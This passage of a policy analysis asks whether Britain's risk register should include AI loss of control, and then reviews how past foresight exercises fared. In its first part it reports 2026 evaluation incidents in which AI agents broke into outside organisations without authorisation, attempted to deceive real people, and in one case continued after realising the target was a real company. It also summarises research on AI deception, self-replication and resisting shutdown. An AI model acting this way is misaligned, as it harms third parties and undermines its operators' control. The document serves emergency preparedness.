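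The investigation was independent but narrow. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could redact non-public information, although METR says the report discloses any redaction that was important to its conclusions. The investigators had to rely on AI tools they call "often-unreliable" for much of the reading. They didn't examine OpenAI's remedies, so the public depends largely on the company's own account of them.

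OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its models gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Anthropic and a contractor had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and the models had internet access although they had been told they didn't. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their pursuit of the goals people intend. That is a fair description of how the incidents began, but it is less convincing for the oldest of the three models, which recognised that it had reached a real company's systems and continued, whereas the newest stopped when it realised this.

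The AI Security Institute (AISI) then had its own incident. It had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to see the most the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, including attempts to deceive real people. The most serious attempt failed because its target was suspicious. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says it was narrowly avoided in several cases.

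Neither figure measures how often an agent will misbehave in ordinary use. Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, while six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the gap mostly reflects what the two organisations were testing and under what conditions.

The delays are more useful to a planner, because they mean that an emergency plan triggered by a call from the developer would sometimes start very late. AISI noticed the behaviour about three days after it began and stopped it within an hour. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, nine days after they began running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and one OpenAI team had seen warning signs in late May. Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April, but it didn't find them until late July. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

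### Contained incidents and lasting loss of control

In each of these cases, people could still stop the agents. OpenAI ended the test runs and quarantined the main model, and AISI shut down its machines. These events show that agents can cause trouble nobody ordered, but not that an AI system can keep running once its operators try to shut it down.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) ranks cases by how severe they are and how hard they are to interrupt. A "deviation" is minor and easy to interrupt, "bounded" loss of control is severe but can be interrupted, and "strict" loss of control is severe and persistent. Most of the 2026 incidents look like deviations. The break-in at Hugging Face was more serious, but still far from strict loss of control.

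Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about how likely loss of control in the strict sense is. They found early signs of the relevant behaviour in the systems of 2025, but not the capabilities needed for a full loss of control. The House of Lords Library describes a similar dispute over when, "if ever", systems that actively undermine human control will become a significant risk. The dispute is partly about how systems will behave as well as what they will be able to do, since a system that could evade control might have no tendency to do so.

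Uuk and colleagues assessed the quality of the evidence in 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate. They asked whether each study measured the right thing and covered all of it, and whether its result would hold outside the laboratory. Overall, they judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the evidence and isn't a probability. Deception had the broadest support. One study supported the ability to replicate and one contradicted it, so they called that evidence "speculative". The best study of whether models understand their own situation found evidence that they don't.

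Success rates in AISI's self-replication tests sound more alarming. PauseAI UK (2026), which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, told MPs that they had risen from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. Both accounts can be right, because a model may pass the steps in a test and still fail on a monitored network, and none of the 19 studies scored highly for realism.

The 2026 incidents, which came after the systems that Uuk and colleagues assessed, provide some of the missing realism. But they were accidents rather than experiments, and safeguards had been reduced or switched off. This evidence can also improve only so far, because no responsible researcher would let a model copy itself across the internet to see whether anyone could stop it. Assessors who require that kind of proof before writing an entry will get it only from a real emergency.

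### A sample entry

The draft below illustrates an acute entry. It describes an emergency that goes beyond anything in 2026 but ends within weeks. It leaves out the extreme case of AI that nobody can ever stop.

| Field | Draft text | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | AI agents under test abroad leave their developer's systems without instruction. They enter a firm that supplies software to British hospitals and councils, and damage records while trying to finish their task | Unintended entry into outside organisations has happened. Disruption of essential services is guesswork |
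| Detection | The developer identifies its agents after nine days | The delay in the Hugging Face case |
| Persistence | Copies on other computers keep running for four weeks after the developer stops its own | Guesswork |
| Assessment period | Five years, as a non-malicious risk | The register's existing rule |
| Likelihood | 3 out of 5, with a range from 2 to 5 | Guesswork, calculated below |
| Human welfare | About 20 deaths from delayed treatment | Guesswork |
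| Essential services | 40 hospitals and 60 councils use paper records for a month | Guesswork, which assessors could check against plans for cyber attacks on health care |
| Other impacts | Costs of several hundred million pounds, public distrust of digital records, and a dispute with the developer's home government; little environmental damage | Guesswork |
| Overall impact | 4 out of 5, because of the disruption to services | Guesswork |
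| Lead department | The department responsible for AI; the Cabinet Office coordinates once several sectors are affected | Proposal |
| Warning signs | Models that replicate or resist shutdown in tests; near misses; unexplained network traffic | Research on the first, the 2026 incidents on the others |
| Response | Developer contacts at all hours, power to disconnect systems, rehearsed paper procedures, a joint technical team | Proposal |

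The likelihood is easier to discuss in parts. Suppose there are two break-ins a year as serious as the one at Hugging Face, and therefore ten in five years. Each has a 4% chance of reaching a supplier of essential British services, and any that does has a 10% chance of lasting for weeks. If the break-ins are independent, the chance of at least one such emergency is:

1 − (1 − 0.04 × 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 3.9%

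All three inputs are invented. If each were half as large, the result would be about 0.5%, a likelihood score of 2. If each were twice as large, it would be about 28%, a score of 5. Experts can at least use the calculation to see where they disagree. If they concluded from new tests that copies could easily survive on other computers, they might raise the 10% to 30%. The result would then be about 11%, a score of 4, and they would not have to debate the other two inputs again.

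The department responsible for AI should lead because it already deals with developers and with AISI. The health department would still look after patients and the local government department would still help councils, but neither has anyone who can find the source, get the developer to act and decide whether a shared system has to go offline.

The Singapore Consensus proposes tracking some of the warning signs, such as the ability to replicate or resist shutdown. Others are more ordinary, such as the unusual data transfers that first alerted AISI's security staff, who weren't looking for a disobedient AI model.

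OpenAI's new internal rule offers a useful standard for the response. When a severe alert comes in, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A government couldn't apply this rule to hospital software, because a shutdown might hurt more people than the agent would. But it could decide beforehand who may order a shutdown and what staff will use instead of the software. It would also need investigators. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks they require, including complete records, interviews with staff and the chance to run the models themselves.

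Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates emergencies in which regaining control is "extremely costly" from those in which it is "impossible". The sample entry covers only the first kind, so the second needs attention elsewhere. For the second, he argues for investing now to limit what an AI system could attack, since a response plan would come too late. A register entry should state that it doesn't cover these emergencies, or ministers may think it does.

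### Proposals, plans and exercises

The British government has already commissioned RAND to study preparedness for loss of control, according to the House of Lords Library. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no agreement on the best warning signs. It recommended a shared definition, criteria for detection, rehearsed escalation procedures and containment measures that developers can use quickly. It also recommended that governments consider mandatory reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

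A threshold matters because people otherwise spend the first hours arguing about what they are dealing with. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening in exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a crisis over a fictional AI model. AISI helped develop the exercises, but the scenario was criminal misuse, and no comparable exercise on loss of control seems to be public. An unintended emergency would probably cause more confusion, since at first nobody would know whether a criminal was behind it.

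The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has argued for preparation as well as prevention. The 2023 briefing by Janjeva and colleagues, published jointly by the Centre and a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, called Britain "inadequately resilient" to AI risks. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* cites two of the Centre's researchers, who want measures to "anticipate, prevent, prepare and respond" in case powerful models spread widely within a few years. This concern is broader than loss of control, but a response team would be useful in either case.

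In Parliament, the interest has produced more questions than plans. Lord Fairfax of Cameron secured a short debate for January 2026 on keeping advanced AI controllable, and over 100 parliamentarians support ControlAI, a group that wants to ban superintelligent AI. A ban is a preventive measure and wouldn't give a hospital a plan for responding to a loss of control. PauseAI UK made more practical proposals to the MPs examining the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It wanted operators of essential services to have a tested way to disable their AI systems and a fallback for running without them. Otherwise, it argued, an operator might keep a compromised system running to avoid a blackout. It also wanted AI incidents reported to AISI within 72 hours. The group openly aims to slow AI development, but these measures would make sense even to someone who doesn't share that aim.

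The government has promised ways to respond to incidents with AI agents but still has not published a plan. Narayan's answer of 5 March about coordinating preparations for loss of control was mainly about research.

Other countries offer few examples to follow. China has gone furthest in naming the risk. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. That phrase could also cover misuse, so it doesn't prove that China has a loss-of-control scenario. In the United States, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) made loss of control one of three scenarios for testing federal readiness. The Future Society, an advocacy group, says that California, New York and the EU now require reports of AI incidents, but that there is no federal plan for what to do after a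 system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

International escalation is also unsettled. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes eight criteria, applied in order, and tests them on real incidents. Chatham House, a London policy institute, points out that international bodies can adapt existing crisis arrangements without waiting for a treaty. Those arrangements would help Britain only if it already knew which foreign official or company to call.

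### The case against an entry

Sceptics can fairly call the sample entry speculative, since most of its third column is guesswork. A score of 3 would make it look better supported than it is. This objection holds for strict loss of control, where officials would do better to leave the likelihood blank than to invent one. It is weaker for a bounded emergency, because the British register already gives a very wide likelihood range for a digital resilience failure. Officials could publish the loss-of-control scenario with an equally wide range and low confidence, or keep it under review without a score until they had more evidence, and hospitals could use the description in either case.

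Another worry is that the entry would frighten people or make the government look as if it expected a machine uprising. The wording could do damage. Canada's title "Artificial intelligence runs wild" strayed far from the text beneath it, and "AI agents outside their operators' control" would be safer. But the incidents are already public, and AISI published its own with careful caveats. A register entry can also give the most exposed organisations specific, practical information, which officials in the European exercises found more useful than broad warnings or silence.

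Emergency planners may reply that their plans for common consequences already cover this. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes a related case for general resilience, since damaging AI incidents may become persistent. AISI's experience also supports this view, because ordinary caution by people outside the institute stopped the worst attempts. General plans should therefore get most of the money. But they don't assign the lead department the jobs proposed above. A short entry could do that and refer to existing plans for the rest.

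The most persuasive objection is that governments should regulate developers to prevent the emergency. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, had it been running on the tests. Requiring such monitoring might prevent more harm than adding entries to a register. Lawmakers have begun to address the risk, and Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that loss of control appears in a Californian bill and in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

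If the government could do only one, it should regulate developers, but it can also add a register entry, which takes little work and covers cases that rules for developers would miss. British rules may not bind a company that tests its models abroad. In the European exercises, officials lost much of their leverage when an equally capable model appeared that anyone could download, and there may be no company able to recall such a model. In the British incident, the government's own testing institute, not a developer, was running the agents.

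## Whether past exercises foresaw shocks and changed preparation

A register entry for AI would be of little use if it led to the wrong preparations, as happened in Britain with pandemic influenza before COVID-19. Influenza had been at the top of the country's risk assessments since 2005, with a name, a scenario, scores and a responsible department, so the answer to all four coverage questions was yes. When a different virus arrived in 2020, the country still had no good way to contain it.

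### The wrong pandemic

Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, his first briefing gave the chance of an influenza pandemic as 3% a year, because there had been three in the 20th century, and deaths in the reasonable worst case as 750,000. The national risk assessments had only one other scenario for human infectious disease, an outbreak of a new disease. The health department based that scenario on SARS, a coronavirus that spread in 2002 and 2003.

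| Assessment | Deaths from pandemic influenza | Deaths from a new disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

The 166,730 UK deaths from COVID-19 up to November 2021 were about a fifth of the 2019 figure for influenza but over 800 times the figure for a new disease. Judged by deaths alone, influenza was a fair approximation of COVID-19.

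The scenarios' assumptions about countermeasures were a more serious problem. The influenza scenario left countermeasures out because their effect is hard to predict, while the other scenario assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. No scenario described a new disease that reached pandemic scale and needed contact tracing as a first response. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Chairs statement M1* (2024) concludes that the country "prepared for the wrong pandemic" and notes that it had no system of testing, tracing and isolation that it could expand quickly.

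The Inquiry rejected the claim, made by several witnesses and departments, that COVID-19 was a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it. SARS and a related disease, MERS, had already shown what coronaviruses could do. The Inquiry's view could be hindsight, since experts throughout the Western world had advised that influenza was the greatest danger. But some criticism of the method came years before the pandemic. In 2010 Dame Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to swine flu, worried that people would treat a reasonable worst case as a prediction. In 2013 the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, Sir Mark Walport, told the prime minister that departments used the assessment fairly well to handle emergencies but unevenly to prevent them.

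Katharine Hammond, who from 2016 to 2020 ran the secretariat responsible for the assessments, said it didn't have the staff for multiple pandemic scenarios. With so few staff, it matters which extra scenario officials choose. They would have learned less from a second influenza scenario with twice as many deaths than from one about a virus that mass testing might contain.

Assigning a risk to a department also gave false reassurance. From 2008 to 2019, successive assessments stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for the plan, received only interim plans from two health agencies, and was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed. A check on who owns a risk therefore also needs to establish whether anyone outside the department has read the plan.

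Officials could make the same mistake with AI. If their only scenario were a criminal who uses AI to hack hospitals, planners would train staff to keep intruders out and restore records. They might never set up a way to reach a foreign developer at night and have its AI agents stopped. This is the equivalent of contact tracing, and it would be hard to arrange during an emergency.

### Changes since COVID-19

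Pandemic planners now consider all five routes of transmission, but their plans have changed more slowly than the scenario. In July 2025 the UK Government expected the health department to finish a plan for respiratory diseases that summer before adapting it to other routes. Exercise PEGASUS, the national pandemic exercise, took place that autumn. The Cabinet Office says the exercise's initial findings informed a pandemic strategy published in March 2026, which sets out improvements up to 2030. A full report is due in winter 2026.

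The Cabinet Office and the responsible department now jointly lead on "whole-system" risks, such as a pandemic or a national power cut. The Cabinet Office has also set up a team to challenge the government's assessment of its own response capabilities, and it plans independent panels to examine preparations for the worst emergencies.

In April 2022 a new government board on pandemic capabilities pointed out another gap in the assessments, which still didn't fully cover the risks of responses such as lockdown. Lockdown had contributed to a 25% fall in economic output between February and April 2020. For an AI emergency, assessors would similarly need to estimate the harm from both the fault and shutting the system down.

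### Entries that follow events

The SARS scenario came after SARS, and the broader pandemic scenario came after COVID-19. "Digital resilience failure" entered the register in 2026, two years after the worldwide IT outage it draws on. Horizon scanners outside government also react to surprises. Sutherland and Ockendon (2019) say in *Conservation issues on the horizon* that they began an annual scan partly because conservationists had failed to discuss the environmental harms of biofuels before governments promoted them.

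A real outage is useful to assessors because it shows how long services stay down and which ones fail together. It also helps persuade busy departments to write a register entry. But assessors can copy an event too closely. They expected about 200 deaths from a new disease because they were thinking of SARS. The IT outage would be an equally poor guide to the risk from an AI agent that keeps running.

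Assessors could guard against this by changing one important feature of each event before writing the scenario. After the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, they could ask what would have happened if the agents' copies had kept running once OpenAI ended its tests. Generating a range of scenarios for every risk, as the Royal Academy of Engineering advises, would have much the same effect.

### A scan checked after ten years

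Sutherland and Ockendon's scan is unusual because its organisers went back to check it. In *Ten Years On*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) reviewed the 15 topics in the first scan, from 2009. They searched the scientific literature and news media for signs of each topic's development, and examined how far 12 conservation organisations had become involved.

| Outcome after ten years | Topics |
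|---|---|
| Widespread effects, as with microplastic pollution | 5 |
| Moderate effects | 6 |
| Low effects | 1 |
| Not yet emerged | 3 |

Eleven of the 15 topics (73%) had at least moderate effects. This is a good result for an exercise that looks for little-known issues and costs at most £9,000 a year, but it falls slightly short of the organisers' claim in their blog post that "almost all" the topics had grown in importance. The reviewers were checking their own project, and all nine had taken part in the 2015 scan.

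The 73% is the share of chosen topics that mattered, and it doesn't count important topics the scan missed. A scan could score 100% by choosing 15 safe subjects while missing a development as important as biofuels. The organisers could learn more by also tracking the topics they reject. For the 2015 edition, 18 participants consulted 270 people and collected 83 topics. They scored these, discussed 36 at a meeting and published 15. If the 68 rejected topics turned out to matter as often as the published ones, the scoring would not have helped identify important topics.

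The reviewers also found little relationship between participants' expertise and the topics that ten years of scans had identified, which is mildly reassuring for governments that rely on generalists. But Sutherland and Ockendon say they have struggled to find people who understand the wide range of new technologies, so a panel may miss an AI risk because nobody suggests it.

### The direction and speed of change

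The US National Intelligence Council commissioned an academic study of the first four editions of *Global Trends* before it wrote the fifth. According to the council's *Track Record of Global Trends Works*, the reviewers found that the series had foreseen the rise of China and the decline of Russia, but that China's power had consistently grown faster than expected and that the reports tended "toward underestimation of the rates of change". The reviewers also wanted more on crises and on second- and third-order consequences, and suggested war games as one way to explore them.

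Journalists who looked back at single editions found a similar mixture. Defense One's *What the Intelligence Community Thought Would Happen in 2015* (2014) credits the 2015 edition with foreseeing China's military rise. The Washington Times (2012) notes that the same edition, released months before the attacks of September 2001, mentioned neither al-Qaeda nor a possible terrorist attack on American soil. That edition did predict that terrorists would keep attacking American facilities abroad, so it identified the driver but missed the event, which a register needs. For the 2020 edition, Defense One's *What US Intelligence Thought 2020 Would Look Like* (2020) judges that the analysts got plenty wrong and a lot "at least partially right". Partially right is a lenient standard, because almost any broad statement about the world is partly right after 15 years.

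The short record on AI also contains errors about the speed of progress. The British government's 2023 scenarios and the AI Security Institute's first estimate for cyber tasks both underestimated it, although the official figure for growth in training compute was too high. Such errors matter more to a register than to a twenty-year review. A foresight team that expects a danger in 2035 has still been useful if the danger arrives in 2030, but a register team with a five-year window would have left it out until shortly before it arrived.

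Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* reports that a search for systematic studies of long-range forecasts in general found only a few, all with serious limitations. The ideal test would follow new forecasts made by different methods, but results would take at least ten years. A quicker alternative is to check old forecasts. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) set out to do this for at least 400 forecasts and compare accuracy across methods, subjects and time frames.

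Even five years may be too far ahead to forecast some subjects reliably. The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012) quotes the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Philip Tetlock, who write that most experts do only marginally better than chance at that distance. British assessors also look five years ahead for accidents, and they would face much the same difficulty in forecasting an AI accident.

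### Why scenarios are hard to score

Foresight teams have reasonable objections to being judged on accuracy. Analysts quoted by MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, argue that a warning is most useful early, when it is least certain. They also argue that good analysis can produce a wrong forecast and bad analysis a right one. Duck of Minerva's *Can’t stop thinking about tomorrow…* adds that policymakers who act on a forecast may change the future it describes. If a government read "Open Frontier", the British scenario with rogue AI systems, and then secured the models that anyone can download, the scenario would look wrong.

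These objections are sound, but a team could use them to excuse any failure. Outsiders can at least check the claims in a scenario that have dates attached, such as the two turning points that the 2023 British study wrongly placed in 2025. They can also check whether anyone used the scenario to make a decision.

Likelihood scores in a register look easier to test, but rare events give little feedback. If the yearly chance of an influenza pandemic is 3%, as Hancock's briefing stated, the chance of 20 years without one is:

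0.97²⁰ ≈ 54%

With a yearly chance of 1%, the probability of two decades without an event would be about 82%, and with a yearly chance of 6% it would be about 29%. Two decades without an event would therefore be compatible with all three estimates.

Assessors could test their probability estimates sooner by checking many entries together. Suppose a register gives each of 20 independent risks a 10% chance of occurring in the assessment period. If the estimates are right, about two should occur, and the probability of eight or more is under one in a thousand. If eight did occur, assessors could be fairly sure that their estimates were too low. They would have to count only events as severe as the register's scenarios, and allow for risks that share a cause. The Cabinet Office's 2026 progress report lists the past year's emergencies, including storms, terrorist attacks and a meningitis outbreak,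 but doesn't compare them with the register's scores.

### Scenarios with probabilities

Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) describes a proposal to combine scenario planning with forecasts that put probabilities on particular events. The scenarios suggest what to look for, and the forecasts show which scenario is becoming more likely.

The choice about hospital backups illustrates how this could work. The health department should pay for them if the chance of conditions like those in "Open Frontier" is above one in three. Suppose specialists put that chance at 20% and, for simplicity, treat "Augmented Growth", in which AI is mostly secure, as the only alternative. They choose an early sign that they can check within a year, such as a downloadable model that completes a simulated network attack against active defenders. They give this a 70% chance in the first scenario and 20% in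 the second. If it happens, the chance of "Open Frontier" becomes:

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 47%

The department should now buy the backups. If the year passes without such a model, the chance falls to about 9% and the department can wait. The inputs are invented, and real scenarios overlap more than these two, but the department would know in advance what evidence should change its decision.

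The department could also test how accurate its specialists' forecasts are. Their figures imply a 30% chance of seeing the sign within the year. The Brier score, a common measure of error, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The specialists would score (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 if the sign appeared and 0.3² = 0.09 if it didn't. One result is weak evidence, but after 50 such questions the department could see whose estimates deserve more weight.

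The main obstacle may be institutional, since better accuracy is evidently not enough to make an agency change how it works. For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed national security professionals to find out why American intelligence agencies hadn't systematically adopted prediction markets and polls. They call the lack of adoption surprising because these methods often produce more accurate predictions than traditional analysis.

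### From a finding to a plan or a budget

Even an accurate warning may change nothing. *Ten Years On* found that the proportion of conservation organisations working on a topic had risen for nine of the 15 topics and fallen for six. Sutherland, Clout and colleagues, in *A Horizon Scan of Global Conservation Issues for 2015*, concede that it is hard to trace a policy to their scans because news of an emerging issue tends to come from many sources at once. They give two possible examples. They raised the environmental effects of nanosilver in 2010, and a European Commission committee published an opinion on nanosilver in 2014. They discussed nitrogen trifluoride, a powerful greenhouse gas, in 2011, and it was added to an international reporting standard in 2013. The scan came first in both cases, but that doesn't prove it made a difference.

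*Enhancing the value of horizon scanning through collaborative review* attributes poor uptake to scans detached from organisations' existing priorities. It proposes that organisations review the results together and that each state in advance what would trigger it to act. For example, a hospital trust could decide to rehearse its paper-based procedures once AI agents had disrupted a health service anywhere in the world. A record of that decision would also let a later reviewer check whether the trust had kept to it.

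Risk assessments are most clearly linked to spending when the danger is familiar. In its 2025 action plan, the Cabinet Office reported that 6.3 million properties in England were in areas at risk of flooding and that climate change could raise this to 8 million by mid-century, and it described a ten-year investment programme in the same passage. The plan also included over £1 billion for high-containment laboratories, but only after a pandemic had shown the need.

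A better example of foresight leading to spending is the British government's assessment of how ecosystem collapse could threaten national security. The assessment combined scientific evidence with structured expert judgement. The Cabinet Office says the government has since commissioned a three-year research programme on indicators, early warning, and how damage to nature becomes a security risk.

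No comparable case for AI seems to be documented. The health department adapted the government's AI scenarios to its own work, but this doesn't show that the scenarios changed a plan or a budget. The government funds research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals, but it could have done so without any foresight exercise. None of the exercises or funding in the Cabinet Office's 2026 progress report is specifically for AI. Departments don't always publish their reasons, so an undocumented case may exist.

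The nature programme would be a good model for AI because its three subjects are close to what a register team lacks for loss of control: warning signs, someone to watch them, and an account of how a fault at a developer becomes an emergency in a hospital. The government also plans a large national exercise every year until 2030. If one began with an AI agent acting on nobody's instructions, officials would learn within a day which department believed it was responsible.
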